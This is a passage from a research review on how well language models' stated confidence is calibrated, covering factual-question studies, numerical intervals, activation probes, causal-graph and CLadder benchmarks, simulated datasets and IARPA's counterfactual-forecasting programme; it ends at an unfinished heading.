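We can test this in a randomised trial by grouping people by predicted effect and comparing the treated with the untreated in each group. Suppose a model predicts that a new programme will raise the scores of 1,000 pupils by eight points each, and a coin toss assigns each pupil to the new programme or the standard one. If the pupils on the new programme average 74 and the others 70, the effect in this group is about four points, or about half what the model predicted.

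*Causal Isotonic Calibration for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2023), by Lars van der Laan and colleagues, describes how to repair such predictions. The first step gives each person a substitute for the missing effect. In a trial that assigns treatment by a fair coin, the simplest substitute is twice the outcome for a treated person and minus twice the outcome for an untreated one. Pupil 1 in the earlier table, who would score 70 on the new programme and 60 on the standard one, gets +140 if assigned to the new programme and −120 if assigned to the standard one. Both numbers are far from the pupil's true effect of +10, but they average to it. The paper uses a less noisy substitute, which also draws on estimates of each person's likely outcomes and chance of treatment.

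The second step fits a curve from the predicted effects to the substitutes that never goes down. Suppose three equally large groups have predicted effects of 2, 5 and 8, and their substitutes average 3, 1 and 4. The first two averages are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and assigns both the combined average, 2, while the third gets 4. This corrects the sizes of the predictions and mostly keeps their ranking. Outside randomised trials, the method also requires that the recorded characteristics account for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, which is the same condition under which conditional forecasts reveal effects.

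Calibration in this sense differs from calibration of a stated confidence. A predictor that gives every pupil the average effect of +5 is perfectly calibrated, even if some pupils gain fifteen points and others lose five. This kind of calibration also does not measure how sure anyone should be of the +5. When a language model gives a 70% probability to "the average effect is above three points", the 70% describes uncertainty about a single number. Checking it takes many such claims, each with its own study and sampling error.

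## Studies of models' stated confidence on factual questions

Factual questions avoid most of these difficulties because the correct answer is already on record, so results on them give a baseline for judging causal results. Newer models are much better than 2023 models at indicating which of their answers to familiar questions are wrong, but they are still badly overconfident on very hard questions and when they give a range for an unknown number.

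### Early work, 2022 to 2023

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a version of GPT-3 that was one of the first models to state calibrated probabilities about its own answers. The training data was about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, each labelled with the percentage of questions of that type that GPT-3 answered correctly. They then tested the model on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. Its Brier score was 0.22, better than the 0.34 for a constant probability chosen on the training questions. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant.

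*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied token probabilities in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was right, and measured the probability it gave to "True". These probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, especially when the prompt included worked examples. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer, looked miscalibrated, but a single adjustment that flattened all their probabilities corrected most of the problem.

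RLHF soon became standard for chatbots, and many companies did not give outsiders access to token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat to state the probability that their answers were correct. They compared this with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, which they used as an estimate of the model's own probability. The stated probabilities were usually better calibrated. GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.024 with stated probabilities and 0.078 with sampling on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 0.350 and 0.445 on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the TruthfulQA error to 0.198.

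*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2 on eight sets of questions. Most stated confidences were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. GPT-4 did best, but its average AUROC was only 0.63. On one set of school maths problems, it answered 93.6% correctly and gave every answer 100% confidence, so its ECE was 0.064 but its stated confidence did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. With GPT-3.5, using agreement among five sampled answers raised average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.73. The usual view after these papers was that RLHF distorts a model's internal probabilities, and that asking for a number recovers some of the lost calibration but leaves the model overconfident.

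How well a model's stated confidence is calibrated can depend on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares seven models on a multiple-choice test in English and several African languages. Stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English, but stated confidence was worse in the African languages, with an expected calibration error of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for token probability.

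### Newer models on questions with a single answer

Developers seldom publish calibration results, so most of the evidence comes from outside researchers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) checked the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

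In the broadest comparison, *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of GPT-5, six Claude models from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, and four Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 models. Each model answered 200 unpublished four-option questions three times, giving a probability for each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

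The benchmark's baseline is random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% on every question, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse. A fairer baseline for each model is the score it would get if its stated confidence always equaled its overall accuracy. The last column gives this score for some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Best constant forecast |
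|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.1 falls short of the benchmark's baseline, but its confidence is still informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence is no more informative than a constant. Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have nearly the same accuracy, but their Brier scores are 0.145 and 0.213. They are a better example than the study's headline one, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model and Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, because those two models' Brier scores are equal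 to three decimal places.

One author wrote all the questions, and the human comparison comes from a single volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. On the supposedly unknowable questions, models' stated confidence was typically 25%, but they were right far more often. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence. It may also mean that the wrong options were easier to rule out than the author intended.

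The same models look much worse calibrated on harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, on which Scale AI measures calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale AI's figures from February 2026 put Opus 4.6's error at 46 points with 34% of answers correct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 50 points with 46% correct. A model's calibration on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to its calibration on another.

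Models' stated confidence is now a good guide to whether their answers to ordinary quiz questions are correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.94 for Claude and 0.96 for DeepSeek, far above what Xiong and colleagues found for GPT-4 on other questions. Agreement with three further samples had lower AUROCs, 0.79 and 0.77, because the models often repeated their mistakes. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three extra samples gave the same wrong answer. Rewording the request for a confidence, with the answer held fixed, moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold. All these figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors.

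None of these studies tests the strongest models available in late 2026, so those models could do better than the results suggest.

### Ranges for unknown numbers

Many causal questions are about the size of an effect, so tests of numerical ranges are especially relevant. A calibrated model's 99% intervals should contain the true value 99% of the time. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from a school science competition. One question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is given as a power of ten (10¹³). The small models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok. On average, their 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time.

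Requesting a higher confidence level barely changed how often the intervals contained the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time at a requested level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Intervals built from its token probabilities did better, at 85%, 89% and 90%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of the range it treats as plausible and leaves out the tails. This would explain why coverage levels off, though they do not test it directly. The answer key is also approximate, so some misses may be errors in the key.

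They repaired the intervals with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin. The steps for a 99% target are:

1. Collect intervals for a few hundred questions with known answers.
2. Measure how far each answer lies outside its interval, counting it as negative if it lies inside.
3. Find the distance that about 99% of these measurements do not exceed.
4. Widen every new interval by that distance at both ends.

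Coverage then came close to 99%. The average Winkler score, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the answer, fell from 293 to 119. The guarantee holds only on average and only if the new questions resemble the old ones. This version adds the same margin to every interval, so it can't show which estimates deserve less trust.

Larger models are also overconfident. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, and two DeepSeek models. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The figure was 43% for Opus 4.5 and 10%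 for Haiku 4.5. On data from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%.

Part of the shortfall in coverage could come from the wording of the prompts. One prompt asks for the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without saying what counts as extremely high. It also asks for a "confidence interval", which a model might take to mean the sampling error of a large survey rather than its own uncertainty. Conformal prediction brought coverage close to 95% in most cases by scaling each interval in proportion to its width. It works whatever the cause of the misses, but needs similar questions with known answers.

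### Does more reasoning help?

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* tests six such models on six sets of questions and finds them better calibrated than models that do not reason at length. Hobor and colleagues instead varied how much each model reasoned. Across the nine reasoning models, more effort widened the intervals relative to the estimates but had no significant effect on coverage or on the size of errors. Results varied by model. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% to 39% between low and medium effort, then hardly changed. DeepSeek's reasoning model seemed most accurate at low effort only because it ran out of its token allowance and gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions.

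In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. These results suggest that some reasoning helps, but that more reasoning soon stops helping. The type of question probably matters too. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but more reasoning won't give it a survey result it never learned. Estimating a programme's effect from general knowledge seems closer to the survey case.

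Web search did not reliably reduce errors either. In a small follow-up by Hobor and colleagues, it raised Claude Sonnet's median error by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's errors fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

### Missing knowledge or poor reporting?

If a model's answers are right 40% of the time when it states 95% confidence, it may lack the information to give a better estimate, or it may have that information and fail to reflect it in its stated confidence. The difference matters for training because a model can only learn to state accurate confidence if it has some information to base it on.

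Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Activations are the lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. A probe predicts something from a weighted sum of these numbers, and its weights define a direction in the space of activations. They fitted one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state.

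Both probes worked. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. But the direction that best predicted whether the model was right was almost unrelated to the one that best predicted how confident it would say it was. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

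A second method of finding the directions gave a similarity of up to +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it asked for both a confidence and a solution. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But their joint prompt asks for the confidence first, and they measured activations before the model had written anything, so the cause is unclear.

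They then changed the models' stated confidence by adding or subtracting the confidence direction, which moved Mistral's average on maths problems from 65% to as high as 99% or as low as 23%. When they used the first probe's estimate to choose the adjustment for each question, Mistral's ECE on those problems fell from 35 points to 3, and Qwen's from 36 to 11. They conclude that the models contain the knowledge but their stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

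*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. The model gave nearly all its TriviaQA answers the highest confidence. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while probes of its activations reached 0.62 to 0.84.

These results show that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model could use it on its own. The probes were trained on thousands of graded answers, and they may partly detect how hard a question looks. At best, Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation on new questions, so even a model that reported this signal perfectly would leave much of the variation unexplained. The models are also small, and Claude Sonnet 5's AUROC of 0.94 on TriviaQA suggests that larger models may report far more of the information in their activations, at least about trivia. Fitting such a probe for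 causal claims would require a large set of claims already labeled true or false.

### One agreed answer, cheap to check

Marking answers right or wrong took little effort in these studies. Lin and colleagues generated their arithmetic questions and answers by computer, and Miao and Ungar were able to mark 50 attempts at each question. Checking a single causal claim, however, may require a randomised trial.

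Some failures in stated confidence can be detected without knowing the correct answers. For example, a model should not give "the programme raised scores by more than five points" a higher probability than "it raised them by more than two". *Rethinking LLM Confidence* describes tests of this kind of consistency, in which models that seemed well calibrated gave the logically easier question lower confidence 31% of the time. A model can pass such a test and still give probabilities that are far from the truth.

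Even factual answer keys contain mistakes, which can make a model look overconfident. If a tenth of a key is wrong, a model that is always right and always gives 100% confidence appears to be ten points overconfident. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, cited in the article on Humanity's Last Exam, suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that their program had marked wrong. One model had correctly answered that the tennis player Jimmy Connors won eight Grand Slam titles, but the key listed ten. Such corrections raised DeepSeek's accuracy by four points and Claude's by three. The researchers did not recheck the answers marked right, so the audit could only raise the models' measured accuracy.

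They also removed one question, about the origin of French fries, because its answer is disputed. This does little harm to a trivia test, where it affects one question in a hundred, but a causal test without disputed questions would lack many of those for which a calibrated probability is most useful.

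## Tests whose causal answer is written down in advance

Researchers can get causal questions with clear answers by writing down a causal model and asking only about that model. The model determines the correct answers, so a computer can check each response instantly. Researchers have used causal graphs drawn by experts, puzzles that include a graph and its probabilities, and data simulated from equations. Such tests can contain thousands or even millions of questions, but few studies have used them to measure language models' confidence.

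### Confidence in direct causal links

The most direct measurement of causal confidence comes from the August 2026 study by Kumar and colleagues. They took six published causal graphs, on subjects from lung disease to coal gasifiers, and asked 12 open-weight models whether A directly causes B for every ordered pair of variables. The models had between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered under five prompts, which ranged from bare variable names to definitions, worked examples and requests for reasoning, for a total of about 2.5 million questions. An answer counted as correct if it matched the published graph.

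The models answered yes far too often. On Hepar2, a graph of liver disease, the five largest models found 59% of the direct links on average, but only 9% of the links they proposed were in the graph. The models wrongly reported some kinds of absent link more often than others.

| Relation between A and B in the published graph | Models answered "yes" | Share of those errors stated at 80% or more |
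|---|---|---|
| A affects B only through other variables | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| B directly causes A | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Neither of these | 28.2% | 78.4% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models often correctly identify two variables as causally related, but not whether the link is direct or which way it runs. Munin1, a 186-variable graph for diagnosing muscle disorders, supplies 83% of the questions and so dominates the overall percentages. But the error rate was higher for indirect links than for other absent links on all six graphs, and higher for reversed links on five.

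### Stated confidence and agreement

The study compares four sources of confidence: the number the model states, its token probabilities, agreement across the five prompts and agreement across models of similar size. These are the averages for the five large models, which have at least 31 billion parameters:

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across prompts | 82.0% | 0.127 | 0.77 |
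| Agreement across models | 82.2% | 0.139 | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence | 79.4% | 0.320 | 0.45 |
| Token probabilities | 62.0% | 0.346 | 0.58 |

Accuracy varies because each source comes with its own answer, such as the majority vote for agreement. An AUROC of 0.45 means stated confidence tended to be slightly higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this poor result. The simplest prompt asks whether A causes B, and then for the model's confidence "that A directly causes B". A model that rejects the link might reasonably answer "No, 5%", meaning that a link is 5% likely. Kumar and colleagues' formula treats this as 5% confidence in "No". Qwen3-32B seems to have answered this way. Under the simplest prompt, it was right about 93% of the time on Munin1, but its confidence and accuracy differed by about 92 points. Overconfidence could account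 for a gap of at most seven points, so the model must have been correctly answering "No" and giving a confidence near zero.

The scores for each prompt fit this explanation. Averaged over the large models and the six graphs, the Brier score of stated confidence was 0.50 with bare variable names and 0.45 with definitions added. It fell to 0.18 with worked examples, including "No, 90%", which showed the model how to express confidence in a "No". The fairest comparison with agreement's 0.127 is therefore probably 0.18, not 0.320. The ambiguity doesn't affect the finding about false positives, because "Yes, 90%" means the same on either reading.

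Kumar and colleagues report that no difference between methods is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with only six graphs, their test could not have given a corrected p-value below 0.19, no matter how large the difference. Agreement across prompts had a better Brier score than stated confidence on all six graphs, so its advantage may well be real.

The reported ECE for the large models is 0.016 when confidence is measured by agreement across prompts and 0.205 when the model states its confidence. This version of ECE averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, so 0.016 corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points.

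The best constant forecast is a harder baseline for agreement to beat, and it requires knowing only how many links each graph contains. The table compares this baseline with the large models' agreement across prompts.

| Graph | Variables | Pairs with a direct link | Brier score, agreement | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM (lung disease) | 7 | 19.0% | 0.088 | 0.154 |
| River Status | 15 | 11.9% | 0.209 | 0.105 |
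| COVID (vaccine risks) | 20 | 6.8% | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| Coal Gasifier | 39 | 2.6% | 0.128 | 0.026 |
| Hepar2 (liver disease) | 70 | 2.5% | 0.127 | 0.025 |
| Munin1 (muscle disorders) | 186 | 0.8% | 0.147 | 0.008 |

Agreement clearly beats the constant only on AsiaM, and models may have memorised that graph. Kumar and colleagues gave each model a graph's source and subject and asked it to list the variables. They flagged five models whose lists for AsiaM were close to the real one, and flagged none on any other graph. When asked for the links as well, Llama-3.3-70B came within one edit of the published graph. Four of the five large models were flagged. The one that wasn't, Llama-3.1-70B, had a Brier score of 0.148 on AsiaM, barely better than the constant.

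The comparison is somewhat unfair because the prompts did not say how rare direct links are. Agreement also contains some information about which links are real. Ranking the pairs by agreement across the large models gave an average precision of about 0.27, compared with about 0.07 for a random order. Keeping only the links that at least four of the five prompts supported removed 45% of the proposed links and raised the share that were correct from 25% to 33%. The models' answers therefore seem more useful for ranking possible links than as probabilities.

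Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, can't solve the problem. It divides the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" by a constant before converting them into probabilities. If the scores are 4 and 1, "Yes" gets 95%, and dividing both by three lowers it to 73%. Temperature scaling improved the calibration of Gemma-4-31B's token probabilities, but it never changes which answer scores higher, so the chosen answer always keeps at least 50%. On Coal Gasifier, only 7% of the links the large models proposed were in the graph, so even 50% would be far too high. A better fix would use links with known answers to learn that a "Yes" at 95% is right only about 7% of the time.

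### Can a "false positive" be a defensible claim?

Some of the "yes" answers that Kumar and colleagues count as errors are reasonable, because all five of their prompts open by asking whether A causes B, without the word "directly". In ordinary English, exposure to a virus causes a positive test, even though it does so through an infection.

Whether a link is direct also depends on how much detail the expert included. AsiaM is based on a small example that Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published in 1988. Their network has a variable for "tuberculosis or lung cancer" between the two diseases and the X-ray result, so in that network lung cancer does not directly cause an abnormal X-ray. Removing the variable makes lung cancer a direct cause and leaves seven variables and eight links, the same size as AsiaM. The medical facts are the same in both versions, so a model can't infer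 from medical knowledge alone which one the expert drew.

Experts also drew some of these graphs for diagnosis. A diagnostic network has to give the right probabilities, and different arrangements of arrows can often do that equally well. Graphs of this kind also don't allow loops, so a reversed link can be defensible when influence runs both ways, as it does between income and health. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that each subject has a single reference graph and that they haven't measured how far other experts would agree with it. They therefore can't establish that every false positive is a false causal claim.

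Even so, these defences cover only a small part of the errors. Indirect links have the highest error rate, but they are much rarer than other absent links, so they account for only 9% of the false positives. Reversed links account for another 1.5%. In the remaining 89%, the graph has no causal path from A to B and no direct link from B to A. Experts could have left out some real links, but hardly this many. Saying yes to 28% of pairs in Munin1 would give each variable about 50 direct causes, whereas the published graph has 273 links among 186 variables.

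Another experiment also suggests that ambiguous wording is not the main cause. Four models chose between "A directly causes B", "B directly causes A" and "no direct link". On Munin1, they still proposed a direct link for 13% to 91% of the pairs that had none, depending on the model.

A fairer test would list all the variables and define a direct link from A to B as one where changing A would change B if every other listed variable were held fixed. This would remove the dispute about detail. Experts might still disagree about whether a link exists, so the test would also need graphs from several of them.

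### One piece of evidence, two causal questions

Published graphs test what a model already believes about a subject. Calibration also requires knowing which claims a piece of evidence bears on. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) test this with pairs of questions that give the same evidence word for word.

One pair involves a common way to estimate a school programme's effect, which is to compare how scores changed at schools that adopted it with how they changed at schools that didn't. This works only if the two groups' scores would have followed parallel trends without the programme, so researchers check whether the trends were parallel before it began. Suppose they were parallel in sixth-grade mathematics. That supports the assumption if the study is about sixth-grade mathematics. If the study is about ninth-grade mathematics, the finding concerns the wrong outcome,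 and the correct label is "Wrong Target". A model that responds only to how favourable the evidence sounds will give the same answer both times.

In other pairs, the evidence counts against an assumption. One study uses randomly assigned reminder letters about installing a smart meter to estimate how much meters reduce households' electricity use. But the letters also contain energy-saving tips, and they cut electricity use by 4.6% among households that could not install a meter. This challenges the assumption that the letters affect electricity use only through the meters. It is not evidence for or against a different worry, that the letters led landlords to renovate.

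The test has 49 such pairs, each from a different study setting. Two reviewers who had not seen the answer key agreed with each other on 95 of the 98 questions, so these answers are less open to dispute than the links in a reference graph. Kong and Li ran Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the questions and recorded each model's activations just before it would have answered. They trained a probe on 144 other questions to predict the correct label from the activations. The probe got both questions right in 21 of the 49 pairs with each Qwen model and in 18 with Llama.

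These results do not show that the models would have answered correctly. Qwen2.5 gave its highest score to the correct option on both halves of only four pairs. The gap between the probe and the model's answers resembles the one Miao and Ungar found between activations and stated confidence on factual questions, although the probe had help from labelled examples.

Kong and Li did not measure confidence, though they note that the same design could test it. Evidence of parallel trends in sixth grade should raise a model's probability that the sixth-grade assumption holds, and should have much less effect on its probability for the ninth-grade assumption. A small increase for ninth grade could be reasonable even where the answer in the key is "Wrong Target", because schools that are similar in one grade may be a little more likely to be similar in another.

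### Formal puzzles

Each question in CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, includes all the information needed to answer it, so the correct answer doesn't depend on disputed facts about the world. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item combines a causal graph, a query, a program that computes the answer and a template that turns the problem into English. The questions cover associations, interventions and counterfactuals, and all have yes-or-no answers.

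In one question, talent and hard work both affect admission to an elite institution, and the correlation between them among admitted students is −0.66. The model is asked whether talent affects hard work in this group. The correct answer is no. Students can be admitted for either quality, so admitted students with less talent tend to work harder, even if the two are unrelated among applicants.

In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62.0% of CLadder's questions correctly, or 70.4% when the prompt set out the steps of causal inference. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's program. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%. In earlier work, three trained graduate students scored 94.8% on a sample of 100 questions.

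Clarke and colleagues think these scores most likely come from patterns that models learned from copies of CLadder in their training data. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier, on features such as the first two probabilities in a question and whether the question contains the word "increase", and the classifier scored 87%. When they deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, language models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

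The results for individual question types, however, suggest that the models weren't relying on learned patterns. On one type of counterfactual question, the random forest scored 49%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 94% and GPT-5.6 Sol 93%. On questions like the one about talent, CLadder's program makes the answer depend only on whether the wording is "affect" or "not affect". The random forest scored 100% on these, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 70%, although a model that relied on learned patterns should have found them the easiest. Scoring above chance without the probabilities doesn't necessarily mean that a model has memorised anything either, because many of the stories follow common sense and an informed guess will often be right.

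On CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactual questions, every commercial model that Clarke and colleagues tried scored between 49% and 52%, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79%. The models may lack a general skill, but the uniform scores could also come from the prompt, which asked for one-word answers, or from the answer key.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder is a closed test, in which the question supplies the graph and all the numbers. A model's confidence in its answer is therefore confidence in its own working, as it would be for a sum. A model could be perfectly calibrated on CLadder and still be poorly calibrated about whether a real programme works.

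A few studies have measured confidence on CLadder. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025), two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answered all 10,112 questions and debated their disagreements. Their initial confidence never fell below 60% and was about the same for right and wrong answers. In 577 cases, the model that opened the debate was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer that the debate then corrected. The prompt had told the models to be confident, so these figures probably overstate their overconfidence. Their confidence did fall on the harder types of question. Debate raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84% to 89% and DeepSeek's from 78% to 87%. But models that defended their answers against criticism did not become less confident, and those that changed their answers often became more confident.

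*Recurrent Confidence Chain* (2026) also uses CLadder. It compares a method that carries confidence from one reasoning step to the next against stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement between samples.

Clarke and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 100 times on a question containing the word "hard-working", and it was right every time. When they removed "hard", it was wrong almost every time. A confidence measure based on agreement between repeated samples would give nearly 100% in both cases. Agreement across reworded prompts, which Kumar and colleagues measured, is more likely to expose this sensitivity to wording. Using agreement as a training reward would also risk rewarding consistent mistakes.

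### Statistical pitfalls in simulated data

Real causal questions usually come with data but no causal graph. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, built a benchmark of 75 questions and 75 datasets that imitates this situation. They wrote equations that fix each causal effect, simulated more than 500 cases from those equations, and asked models to draw a conclusion.

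One challenge is Simpson's paradox. Across all patients in a dataset, those who took a drug recovered more often than those who didn't, but within each age group they recovered less often. Age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, so the right comparison is within age groups, and the drug is harmful. The easiest version names age as the variable to adjust for, and the hardest gives no hints.

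Each of the ten models answered once by reading the data directly and once by writing code to analyse it. Each score is the percentage of rubric points earned.

| Model | Reading the data | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.4% | 7.7% |

Code helped most of the stronger models, while Mistral-7B did worse because its programs often failed. The gains were largest when the question gave no hints. On the hardest questions, o4-mini's score rose from 18% to 33%, though it fell slightly on the easiest. All these models are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so their low scores are weak evidence about current systems.

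Another experiment shows that prior beliefs can override data. Du and colleagues gave models data on a drink's health effects and changed only its brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial when its name was "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was "UltraSugar", regardless of what the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time. The datasets were large enough that the models should have relied on them, though giving some weight to a name can be reasonable when data are scarce.

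Du and colleagues did not ask models for probabilities, and their scores can't be used as probabilities. The rubric gives partial credit for steps such as noticing a confounder, so a score of 43% doesn't mean that 43% of the conclusions were true. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its marks differed from those of three statistics PhD students by an average of 11% of the maximum. But the simulated effects are known exactly, so a researcher could use the same datasets to ask a model how likely the drug is to be harmful, and score the answer with a proper scoring rule. Some datasets would leave the answer uncertain even after a perfect analysis, and calibration matters most for those.

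Du and colleagues also tested models on a real dataset about research funding in the Netherlands, for which nobody had written down the causal answer in advance. The models attributed differences in success rates to gender bias or to Simpson's paradox. All of these answers were marked wrong because a careful reanalysis had found no statistical evidence of bias in any discipline. But *Gender contributes to personal research funding success in The Netherlands*, the journal article that first analysed the data, reached a different conclusion, and a lack of significant evidence does not prove that there was no bias. A model that gave "gender affected these decisions" a probability of 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25 whichever analysis the answer key followed, while a confident model's score would depend on which analysis was chosen.

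## Simulated worlds where an intervention can be replayed

Graphs and short equations give clear answers, but they leave out much of what makes real forecasting hard, such as many actors influencing one another over time. A strategy game or an epidemic model includes more of this, and a researcher can still save the state of the simulated world, change one thing in a copy and run both versions forward. A forecaster who has read a description of the saved state predicts what will happen in each version. In the real world only one of these outcomes would occur, but here the researcher observes both and can score both forecasts with an ordinary scoring rule.

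### FOCUS: counterfactual forecasts by people

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tried this approach with people. After an intelligence failure, reviewers often conclude that analysts would have avoided the mistake if they had, for example, double-checked an assumption. IARPA's programme page, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, notes that hardly anyone had measured how often such conclusions are right. FOCUS therefore had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. It planned to include reports of Civilization games played by computers. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, one of the competing teams included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers and some of the forecasters who had excelled in an earlier IARPA tournament.

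Widmer, Summerville and colleagues describe how another group worked in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*. Participants trained for an hour on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi, and for three hours on a structured way of reasoning. They then worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days, answering 18 questions, six about each of three changes to the original course of events. Each member looked up what had actually happened, listed at least five causal factors with their direction and size, and assigned probabilities to the possible answers. The team then discussed its disagreements, and members revised their forecasts.

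The group compared ways of combining these forecasts. Counting each member's initial forecast as well as the final one worked best, improving the score by 0.0066 over an unweighted combination. Giving more weight to members who rated themselves as confident improved it by 0.0009, and giving more weight to those whose teammates were confident in them made it 0.0034 worse. Confidence may therefore have been a poor guide to accuracy on these questions. But Widmer and colleagues don't report the overall score or margins of error, and differences this small could be due to chance.

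Few other results are public. IARPA says in its summary that FOCUS helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but it gives no accuracy figures there. The programme therefore provides a tested design but no human score to compare language models with.

### ForecastBench-Sim

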